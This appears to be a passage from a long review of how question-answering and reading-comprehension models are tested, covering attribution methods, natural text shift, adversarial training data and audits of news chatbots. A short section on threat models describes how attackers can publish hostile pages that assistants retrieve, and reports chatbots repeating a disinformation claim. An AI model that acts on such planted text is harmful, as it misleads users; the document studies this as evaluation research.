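| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention, all layers at once | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
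| Attention, layer by layer | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

### How far to trust the ranking

The samples are small. On the yes/no questions, the difference between 84% and 72% is six correct predictions (42 against 36), and on the bridge questions the best method beat SHAP by one question. In Ye and colleagues' significance tests, the layer-by-layer method was significantly better than every other method on the yes/no questions, but not significantly better than SHAP, integrated gradients or the older attention method on the bridge questions.

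They also chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same questions they then scored, which inflates every method's accuracy. The confidence row gives an idea of how much. Confidence had an AUC of 49.8% on the yes/no questions, which is no better than chance. (AUC is the probability that a random example with label 1 gets a higher value than a random example with label 0.) Yet with the best threshold, confidence reached 64% accuracy, 12 points above always guessing the more common label. The 72% for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients looks less impressive given that it is only 8 points higher.

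AUC does not depend on a threshold, and the layer-by-layer method still led on AUC for the yes/no questions, with 87.9% against 75.2% for integrated gradients. That lead is probably real for this model. On the bridge questions, its AUC was 81.7%, against 79.1% for the older attention method, and on adversarial SQuAD the older method was slightly ahead.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than scores for single words. The toy models give a reason to expect this, but the experiment is weaker support than it seems. On the yes/no questions, the pairwise methods other than the layer-by-layer one did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Also, f adds up the scores of all pairs that contain an edited word, which discards information about which words interact. The layer-by-layer method may have performed best because it measures the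 influence of attention more accurately, not because it scores pairs.

Every result also comes from RoBERTa, trained once on HotpotQA and once on SQuAD. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, possibly because answers tend to appear in the first paragraph. None of the methods could have indicated this effect, because they attribute answers only to words or pairs of words.

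The results only partly support Ye and colleagues' objection to deletions and interpolated inputs. Archipelago's poor performance is consistent with it. But the best-performing method relies on states that no text can produce, because a word's attention weights normally sum to 1, and halfway along the path they sum to ½. LIME and SHAP, which delete words, also did better than guessing on all three sets. An unrealistic input can therefore help predict how a model will respond to a realistic one, but this has to be tested because the method doesn't guarantee it.

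*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is no such guarantee for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. (Linear means that if one model is a weighted mix of two others, its scores are the same mix of theirs.) For any moderately flexible class of models, these methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring behaviour. The toy models show how this can happen. Integrated gradients gave both of them scores of ½ and ½, but deleting one word changes only the first model's answer. The theorem doesn't rule out that these methods sometimes succeed, so it is consistent with the 72% on yes/no questions.

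Bilodeau and colleagues also find that once a tester has decided what to find out, repeatedly running the model on changed inputs can beat many complex attribution methods. If the tester has already written the romance edit, running the model on it is more reliable than using any attribution method. Attribution scores are more useful for choosing which edit to write, which is how Mudrakarta and colleagues used them.

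### Explanations of language models

A language model can also explain its answers in words. In 2026, several studies tested whether these explanations help someone predict the model's answers to other inputs, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. The studies define "counterfactual" differently.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, picked at random, and the second is called the "counterfactual", though the passage doesn't change and the second question needn't be an edit of the first. GPT-5 mini receives the passage, the first question and the tested model's answer to it, and predicts that model's answer to the second question. It then predicts again with an explanation of the first answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*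 (2026) uses the same two phases, with both people and language models making the predictions.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions in Hong and Roth's study. The important sentences and words are identified by altering parts of the passage and checking how the output changes.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
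|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Important sentence and words together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words were useless here, although word scores helped in Ye and colleagues' study. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks are very different. A high score for "documentary" helps predict the model's answer when an edit replaces that word, but is little help in predicting its answer to an unrelated question.

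Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answers much easier to predict, but much of the gain seems to come from information about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict what the other two models would answer, it still added 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one of their examples, the reasoning states that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the explanation makes it easy to predict that the model will abstain. This helps the predictor, but it doesn't show that the reasoning describes how the model reached its first answer.

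In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use "counterfactual" in the stricter sense of an edit to the original prompt. Their program looks for odd behaviour in responses to prompts, mostly from real users, then edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function in a short piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

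They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions about Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

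Karvonen and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients or attention methods, so their discouraging result may not apply to attribution. They only allowed tools to read the model's internal activity, because altering it can come close to running the experiment itself. Ye and colleagues' method alters attention, which may partly explain why it predicted behaviour when these tools didn't. The models, tasks and kinds of edit also differ, so the comparison is inconclusive.

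Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training models to predict their own behaviour. They showed models their own responses and asked whether a particular edit would have changed them. After training, the models improved on edits and prompt sources they hadn't seen. They also improved on questions with a planted hint, where they had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer.

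Success with planted hints alone is weak evidence that explanations predict behaviour more generally. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a predictor a model's reasoning and asked it to choose the model's answer to a changed question. Karvonen and colleagues report that one method in that paper gained 35 percentage points when the change involved a planted hint, but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

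## Naturally changed and newly collected text

In every test described so far, someone altered an input to expose a fault. But text also differs from a model's training data for ordinary reasons, for example because people wrote it for another website or an editor has since revised it. Tests on such text are realistic almost by definition, and they better show how often models fail in normal use. They also offer less control, since a new article can differ from those in the training data in many ways at once.

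### Rebuilding SQuAD from other sources

For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the process that produced SQuAD 1.1 on text from four sources. These were Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length and paid online workers to write and answer questions, using nearly the same instructions and software as SQuAD. Each new set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. Earlier comparisons between datasets had changed the source text, the workers and the question-writing method at the same time, so it was hard to tell which change had lowered the scores.

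They ran more than 100 models that developers had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard. For a human comparison, members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others. These are the drops in F1 from the original SQuAD:

| New test set | Models, average | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
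| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row works as a control, because the kind of text stayed the same. Human scores fell 2.7 points there, and only another 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon. Compared with their Wikipedia scores, the models dropped 12.5 points on Reddit and 15.9 on Amazon. XLNet, the top model on the leaderboard, matched the human score on SQuAD (95.1) but scored 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, where people scored 92.1.

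The people had presumably read plenty of reviews and forum posts, whereas most of the models had learned to answer questions only from encyclopedia paragraphs. Broader training might close some of the gap. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on six question-answering datasets for a 2019 competition. The best of them beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others were hardly more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone.

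It is still unclear what makes the reviews and posts harder. They may lead to more of the kinds of questions that models answer poorly. To check this, Miller and colleagues took each model's F1 on every type of answer in SQuAD and reweighted it by how common that type was in the new set. On Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed general knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. However, reweighting by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none of the loss.

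### Had developers overfitted to the test?

For four years, developers had chosen which models to submit partly based on earlier SQuAD scores. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, where a change to a model helps only on that test's questions. If this had happened, newer models should keep improving on the old test but level off on the new Wikipedia questions.

Scores on the new test kept rising with scores on the old one. Each extra point on the old test went with 0.92 points on the new one, and a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.99). The slope is slightly below 1, so the leading models lost a bit more than the weak ones. XLNet lost 2.7 points and one version of BiDAF lost 0.7. A little overfitting could cause this difference, but it can't explain why people also lost 2.7 points. The new questions probably contain more mistakes. When the researchers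 removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the models gained 0.86 points on average.

The same kind of comparison can expose models that trained on the evaluation questions. SQuAD has a public development set and a hidden test set. Only three models scored unusually well on the development set, and all three had trained on it. The reassuring result therefore applies to models whose developers could not see the test answers, and it doesn't rule out contamination in language models.

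### What the straight line means

Scores on the other three sources also rose with SQuAD scores. The slopes were 1.02 for the *Times*, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, and R² was between 0.89 and 0.97. A model that did better on SQuAD nearly always did better on Amazon reviews, so SQuAD scores were useful for choosing a model, though not for predicting how well it would perform. The main exception was XLNet, which lost nearly 10 points on the *Times* while similar models lost far less.

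A slope of 1.36 might suggest that better models are also more robust, since their losses are smaller. But losses have to shrink as scores approach 100. Miller and colleagues found that a straight line fits better on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. The probit of a score is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Converting some of their scores gives this:

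| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Gap, points | Gap, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BERT, large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

Over years of progress on SQuAD, models improved on both kinds of text, but a change of source lowered their scores on this scale by about as much as before.

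Miller and colleagues also tested their models on Jia and Liang's distractors. R² was 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent, lower than for any of the four new sets. A model's ordinary score therefore predicts its performance on Amazon reviews better than its performance on distractors, which suggests that distractors test something the ordinary score does not fully measure.

### Passages from Wikipedia's edit history

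Wikipedia articles keep changing after someone has built a benchmark from them. Wu and colleagues used those changes as a source of edits that nobody wrote with a model in mind:

1. Collect the full edit history of each article behind a dataset, and compare each revision with the one before it.
2. Keep the paragraphs that an editor modified, as long as both versions are longer than 500 characters.
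3. Find the dataset's passages among the earlier versions and swap in the later ones. If an earlier version appears more than once in the history, pick one of its revisions at random.
4. Keep a new passage only if it still contains every recorded answer to at least one question.

The last step removes edits that change the answer, though these are common. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, generated 16,896 questions from revised articles in its first month, and 683 of them (4%) needed a new answer a month later. That rate is probably higher than normal, because the questions came from sentences that editors had already changed once. Wu and colleagues' test therefore covers edits that should leave the answer unchanged, unlike the expert-written edits in contrast sets.

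The effects on SQuAD were small. For sixteen encoder models, F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. These are relative changes, so a fall from 90 to 89.1 counts as 1%. The largest drop Wu and colleagues give, 3.06%, covers only the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The same model did slightly better on the unanswerable ones, and its overall drop was 1.23%. Most language models also changed by about 1% or less on SQuAD 1.1.

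### How the challenge sets produce larger drops

Models' scores dropped much more on two "challenge sets" that Wu and colleagues built from the encoders' failures. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.16% to 85.9%, and one small Gemma model lost nearly 17% of its score.

The selection favours failures in two ways. The program drops every question on which no encoder went from right to wrong. It also compares each pair of versions in both directions and treats the version that the encoders handled better as the "original". Because the originals must be SQuAD passages, this tends to exclude pairs in which the edit helped the models. Even if edits only changed the models' answers at random, with as many gains as losses, this procedure would produce a set on which the encoders did badly.

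Some language models took both the full test and the challenge set, so the effect of the selection is visible:

| Relative change on SQuAD 1.1 | All edited passages | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −12.11% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.2% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.80% | −9.82% |

The challenge sets provide evidence that different kinds of model share weaknesses, because the language models were not used to choose the questions. They provide almost no evidence of how often an ordinary edit causes an error.

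Some of these failures may also be due to the edit rather than the model. GPT-4o's drop on the 234-question SQuAD 1.1 challenge set amounts to 17 more wrong answers (201 right instead of 218). If 14% of the set's questions were invalid, the rate annotators found in a sample of SQuAD 2.0 failures, about 33 would be flawed, which is more than the 17. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o's errors fell on flawed questions, but the errors a strong model still makes are the most likely to involve them.

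Other failures are clearly model errors. One SQuAD question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago, and the answer is Jon Corzine. A later version of the passage adds more alumni, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B changed their answer from Corzine to him. An ordinary Wikipedia edit had in effect added a distractor, which supports Ye and colleagues' claim that distractors can occur naturally.

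### Does a surviving answer stay correct?

Wu and colleagues also edited passages from seven other datasets and tested thirteen language models on them. The average score fell by 22.24% on DROP, by 9% to 13% on TyDi QA and three adversarial datasets, by 4.71% on HotpotQA and by 3.89% on BoolQ. They conclude that natural edits significantly impair models' ability to reason with numbers.

The DROP result is doubtful because the fourth step in the pipeline keeps a question only if its recorded answer appears in the new passage. This is a reasonable check on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the text, but DROP's answers often come from counting or arithmetic. Suppose a question asks how many field goals a team kicked, the recorded answer is 2, and an editor adds a missing third kick of 42 yards. A simple text search would find the "2" in "42" and keep the question, and a model that correctly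 answers 3 would be marked wrong. The filter would also remove much of DROP's arithmetic, because calculated answers usually aren't in the passage.

The human validity check covered only SQuAD 2.0, so nobody knows how many of the DROP failures are genuine. The results also vary strangely with model size, with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 losing 43% and the 3-billion-parameter version 8%, which suggests that the question set was small. Relative changes exaggerate losses when the starting score is low, since a fall from 30% to 17% is a relative drop of 43%.

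HotpotQA has a milder form of the same problem. An edit can leave the final answer in place but remove the fact that links it to the question. The drops on HotpotQA are at least consistent, between 2.6% and 5.9% for every model.

### Which edits cause errors

Wu and colleagues sorted the SQuAD 2.0 edits by purpose, such as correcting style, adding information, or vandalizing the text. The mix of purposes was about the same whether or not models failed, and a few acts of vandalism helped the models. The size of the edit also made almost no difference.

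Encoders failed more often when an edit changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of answerable questions that every encoder got right both times, but in only 34.5% of questions where at least one encoder failed. This fits the evidence that encoders match the question to a similar sentence, because rewording that sentence can remove the similarity. Edits to the answer sentence are also the most likely to damage the evidence for the answer, so some of the pattern may come from the invalid 14%.

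### Training on altered text

Next, Wu and colleagues added edited versions of SQuAD's training passages to the training data of six encoders. The gap between original and edited passages narrowed for nearly all of them, but this can happen in two ways. These are F1 scores on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set:

| Model | Original passages, before → after | Edited passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
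| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| BERT, large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| DeBERTa, large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

The gap between DistilBERT's performance on the original and edited passages halved, but more than half of that reduction came from worse performance on the originals. BERT and RoBERTa got worse on both the original and edited passages. DeBERTa's result is the most encouraging. On the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, all six models improved on the edited passages.

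Training on artificial changes also helped. Wu and colleagues used thirteen kinds, including swapped letters, scanning errors, deleted words and synonyms. In some cases, training on these improved performance on naturally edited text more than training on natural edits did. This is surprising because text full of swapped letters looks very different from text edited by Wikipedia editors. Perhaps any disturbance during training makes a model rely less on exact wording.

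Part of the gain may come from how the questions were selected, though. The challenge sets contain questions that these same encoders got wrong after an edit, and a model retrained on ordinary data with a different random start would probably get some of them right by chance. That retrained model would be a better comparison than the original. The artificial changes were also random noise, so this experiment doesn't show that training on distractors or counterfactual edits would help with natural text.

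### Passages that drift from the training version

In a follow-up study, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) found evidence that models do worse the more a passage differs from the version they saw in training. They tested eight models whose training data is public. They measured how similar in meaning each edited passage was to the text of the same article in that data, sorted the passages into ten bands by similarity, and compared accuracy between bands. They left out questions that a model could answer without the passage.

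Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased, by an average of about 6.6 percentage points for each 0.1 drop in similarity (on a scale where 1 is identical). The most striking case is OLMo 2 7B on BoolQ, whose accuracy fell from 71.1% in the top similarity band to 12.5% in one of the lowest.

BoolQ has only yes/no questions, so 12.5% is far below chance. This is probably because the filter removed the 49% of questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage, leaving those where its first guess was wrong or where it had abstained. When a passage stops being useful, the model falls back on the same response and is wrong again. The figure therefore shows that the passages had stopped helping, but the decline would be less steep on ordinary questions. One right answer out of eight would also give 12.5%, so the band may contain very few questions.

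The team also couldn't search a BoolQ passage for its answer. After inspecting the edited set, they removed only passages shorter than 56 characters, so some of the remaining passages may no longer contain enough information to answer the question. Their human test is evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Doctoral students answered questions from every similarity band in four of the datasets, and their accuracy didn't fall consistently as similarity fell.

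Even so, the results don't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The question writers worked from older versions of the passages, so a passage that differs more from the training text usually differs more from the question's wording too. A model that relies on matching words would do worse for that reason alone. Consistent with this, the decline was steep on SQuAD 2.0 and much gentler on HotpotQA, which Wu and colleagues describe as less dependent on surface wording. All eight models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

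### Newer models with new documents

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on questions that a GPT model had written from Wikinews articles from 2020 to 2024. Without the article, accuracy ranged from 67% to 80% depending on the year, and was lowest for 2024. With the article, it was about 96% for every year. There is no sign that the model read newer text less accurately, though the questions were probably easy.

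Rewriting the articles affected accuracy more than their age did. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.8% when Gemini 1.5 revised the 2024 articles, while revision by a GPT model made no difference. Some of the drop may be due to information that Gemini left out.

Commercial chatbots also answer questions about the news well, although they have to find the relevant text themselves. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) collected 12,600 answers over 14 days. Average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best four models were above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash made an error about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in 7. An error could come from a bad search as easily as from bad reading.

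Comparisons between old and new material can mislead, because the new material may simply be harder. All nine models tested on *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a set of human-written puzzles that doesn't test reading comprehension, scored lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Grok 4.7 scored 24 points lower and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 16 points lower, but the training data for both models extends past the dates of the newest puzzles, so the puzzles' newness can't explain these drops.

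Models have more trouble with a revised document when they are also given the old version. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on questions about a 2025 reform in Vietnam that merged provinces and changed other local boundaries. Given a passage from after the reform, small models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they were given both an old and a new passage in the same style, 14% to 30% of their answers were out of date, and adding the date of each passage lowered this by at most 4 percentage points.

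The style of the passages also seems to matter. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one followed a fixed template, 32% to 62% of the small models' answers were outdated. Part of this came from difficulty with the excerpts, since up to 34% of answers were outdated even without the old passage. Five other models, which apparently knew about the reform from training, gave outdated answers in at most 16% of these cases. They also differ from the small models in size or developer, so knowing about the reform may not explain their lower rate.

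## What the tests predict about deployed systems

Suppose a deployed system answers 90% of ordinary inputs correctly, but only 60% of inputs that contain a distractor. If 2% of its inputs contain one, its overall accuracy is 89.4% (0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 60). If 30% do, it is 81%. In general:

deployment accuracy = Σ (share of inputs of type i) × (accuracy on type i)

If each input belongs to exactly one type, a system's overall accuracy depends on how common each type is and how accurate the system is on it. A stress test measures only the accuracy, so the same 30-point drop on inputs with distractors could lower overall accuracy by less than one point if they make up 3% of inputs, or by nine points if they make up 30%.

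Which of two systems is more accurate overall can also depend on the share of inputs that contain distractors. Suppose system A scores 92% on ordinary inputs and 50% on inputs with distractors, while system B scores 90% and 70%. B is more accurate overall once more than about 9% of inputs contain a distractor.

People outside the companies rarely know these shares. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarizes a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, in which 42% named follow-up questions as a use of news chatbots, 35% named current news and 34% named summaries. The five uses listed add up to 174%, so some people named more than one. The survey counts people rather than inputs, and it doesn't measure how often a chatbot's search results include a misleading page.

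The second factor is also uncertain, because a stress test's examples may be harder than real inputs of the same type. For example, multiplying AddSent's worst-of-five score by the share of real inputs with distractors would overstate the drop in performance.

### Ordinary scores as predictors

Stress tests would matter less if a model's ordinary score predicted its performance on other text. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does by comparing F1 on SQuAD with average F1 on 15 other datasets for over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The other datasets included the four rebuilt SQuAD sets, English exams, film plots and medical articles.

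Nearly all the models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. For fully fine-tuned models, a single trend line predicted the average score on the other datasets well from the SQuAD score. Awadalla and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's distance above that line. If the line predicts 55 F1 for a model and it averages 60 on the other datasets, it has 5 points of effective robustness.

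Most differences between models had no clear effect on this measure. Encoders did no better or worse than other designs, and larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference either.

The method of adapting a model to the task did affect its effective robustness. Models that answered from a prompt with no examples (zero-shot) or a few examples (in-context learning) were above the line. When the team fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell.

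But the in-context models were more robust only in the sense that their scores fell less between SQuAD and the other datasets. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets, so the in-context model's gap was smaller because its SQuAD score was lower. A zero-shot model also never trained on SQuAD's questions, so there is less reason to expect its score to fall on other datasets. The result suggests that today's prompted systems lose little accuracy when they move away from Wikipedia text, but it doesn't show that they do well on the new text.

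The trend also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, a higher SQuAD score brought a smaller gain than on other datasets, and most prompted models lost their advantage. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

### Natural text and adversarial tests

Awadalla and colleagues did not test models on altered inputs, so their results can't show whether a model that handles film plots well also resists distractors. Miller and colleagues tested leaderboard models on both kinds of data but compared the score on each kind only with the ordinary SQuAD score.

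Their R² values, 0.73 for AddSent and at least 0.89 for the new sources, limit how far the two kinds of test can disagree. If the same models produced both, the correlation between AddSent and a new source must be at least

√0.89 × √0.73 − √((1 − 0.89) × (1 − 0.73)) = 0.63

The two kinds of test therefore rank these models in a broadly similar order. This is expected, since the models range from BiDAF to XLNet and the strong ones are better at nearly everything. But someone choosing a system usually compares models of similar strength, whose order can change between tests, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 when Lee and colleagues added distractors.

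### Training on questions written to fool a model

Developers also train models on adversarial questions, hoping that learning from hard cases will make them do better everywhere. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning online workers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar encoder, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool.

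All three groups wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 passages, the openings of Wikipedia articles. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question on which the model's F1 was below 40%, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

From the BERT group's passages, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each:

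- only the questions that fooled BERT
- a random sample of the questions from workers who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded
- a random sample of the questions from workers with no model to fool

For each passage, the three sets contain the same number of questions. The team trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times over. They then tested the models on three older adversarial datasets, whose writers had tried to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, and on twelve other datasets, including SQuAD, HotpotQA and NewsQA. Averaging their exact-match scores within each kind of test gives this:

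| Model and test data | Fooled BERT | Tried to fool BERT | No model to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT, other | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa, other | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA, other | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training data usually helps on adversarial tests and hurts on other data. The averages support this, but most of the harm comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. When RoBERTa was trained on questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, it gained about 9 points on the adversarial tests and lost just over 1 point on the other data. Training only on the questions that did fool BERT brought no further gain and lowered RoBERTa's score on the other data by almost 5 more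 points.

One possible reason is that a model also "fails" when a question's recorded answer is wrong, so keeping only the questions it fails will collect these errors. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

The bonus also changed what people asked about. In test sets of 1,130 questions, those beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 50 in the set that fooled BERT, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 587. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. A model trained on these questions gets a mix of question types that few other datasets share.

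The main exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 24.4 after training on ordinary questions and 38.1 after training on the "tried to fool" set. DROP is itself adversarial, since all its questions had to fool BiDAF. The BERT group had also written more questions that needed numerical reasoning.

Mixing in ordinary data reduces the performance drop on other datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, training on questions written to fool a model still raised RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial tests by about 8 points, and lowered its average score on the other datasets by less than 1 point. The study tested only fine-tuned encoders, so it doesn't establish whether a prompted language model would face the same trade-off.

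### Which attacks are realistic?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can see and change, and what they want. Ye and colleagues object that many published attacks match no real threat model. Their objection applies well to AddAny, whose search needs the target model's probabilities.

Part of this objection is out of date because deployed assistants now search the web and open files that strangers wrote. Someone who wants to influence an answer can publish a page and wait for an assistant to read it. Hostile text is therefore a realistic input, even if the attacker knows nothing about the model.

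UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*, which relays a *Japan Times* article, reports that before the US elections of November 2026, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated a baseless accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas when the company NewsGuard asked about it. The accusation showed signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited the fact-checks.

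Microsoft attributed the failure to an initial lack of reliable information. If so, the problem was partly one of retrieval, because no search could have found a correction that nobody had written. But a careful reader with only one doubtful source would have said that the claim was unconfirmed.

Assistants often resist older false claims. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

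These false stories are readable prose, unlike triggers, which are strings of unrelated words. The most similar stress tests are probably the passages that contradict what a model learned in training. A model's resistance to well-known falsehoods may depend on that training, which would not help with an accusation made last week. GPT-5.1 showed this pattern in Lai and Huang's study.

Inputs that a system always gets wrong may be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds one can produce more like it. Under attack, a system's accuracy on its worst inputs therefore matters more than its average accuracy. Worst-of-five scores such as AddSent's overstate the error rate in ordinary use, but they are closer to the rate a persistent attacker would cause.

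### Audits of assistants in use

Field audits put questions to finished products instead of bare models. One of the most widely cited is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged over 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used 30 core news questions, and some added local ones.

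According to the EBU (2025), 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The rate was 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, according to Radiodays Europe, an industry conference. The assistants refused to answer less than 1% of the time.

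Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership-research organization repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in summer 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Newer audits of chatbots' answers about elections found widely different error rates. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots in October 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of the answers had a clear factual error. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares this with an error rate of almost 40% from Forum AI, an AI evaluation company that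 tested eight models.

A news agency reported Forum AI's figure without the number of questions or the scoring rules, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Answer length alone could produce a gap this large, because both figures count answers with at least one error, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. If 2% of an assistant's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 25 claims has a 40% chance.

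The average error rate in the IFPG results also hides differences between models and in how much harm an error can do. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate, but the rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. For a question about a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. That error could keep someone from voting, but the formula at the start of this section gives it the same weight as a wrong football score.

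Anthropic questioned the testing behind Claude's figure, telling NPR that IFPG had run part of the study through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

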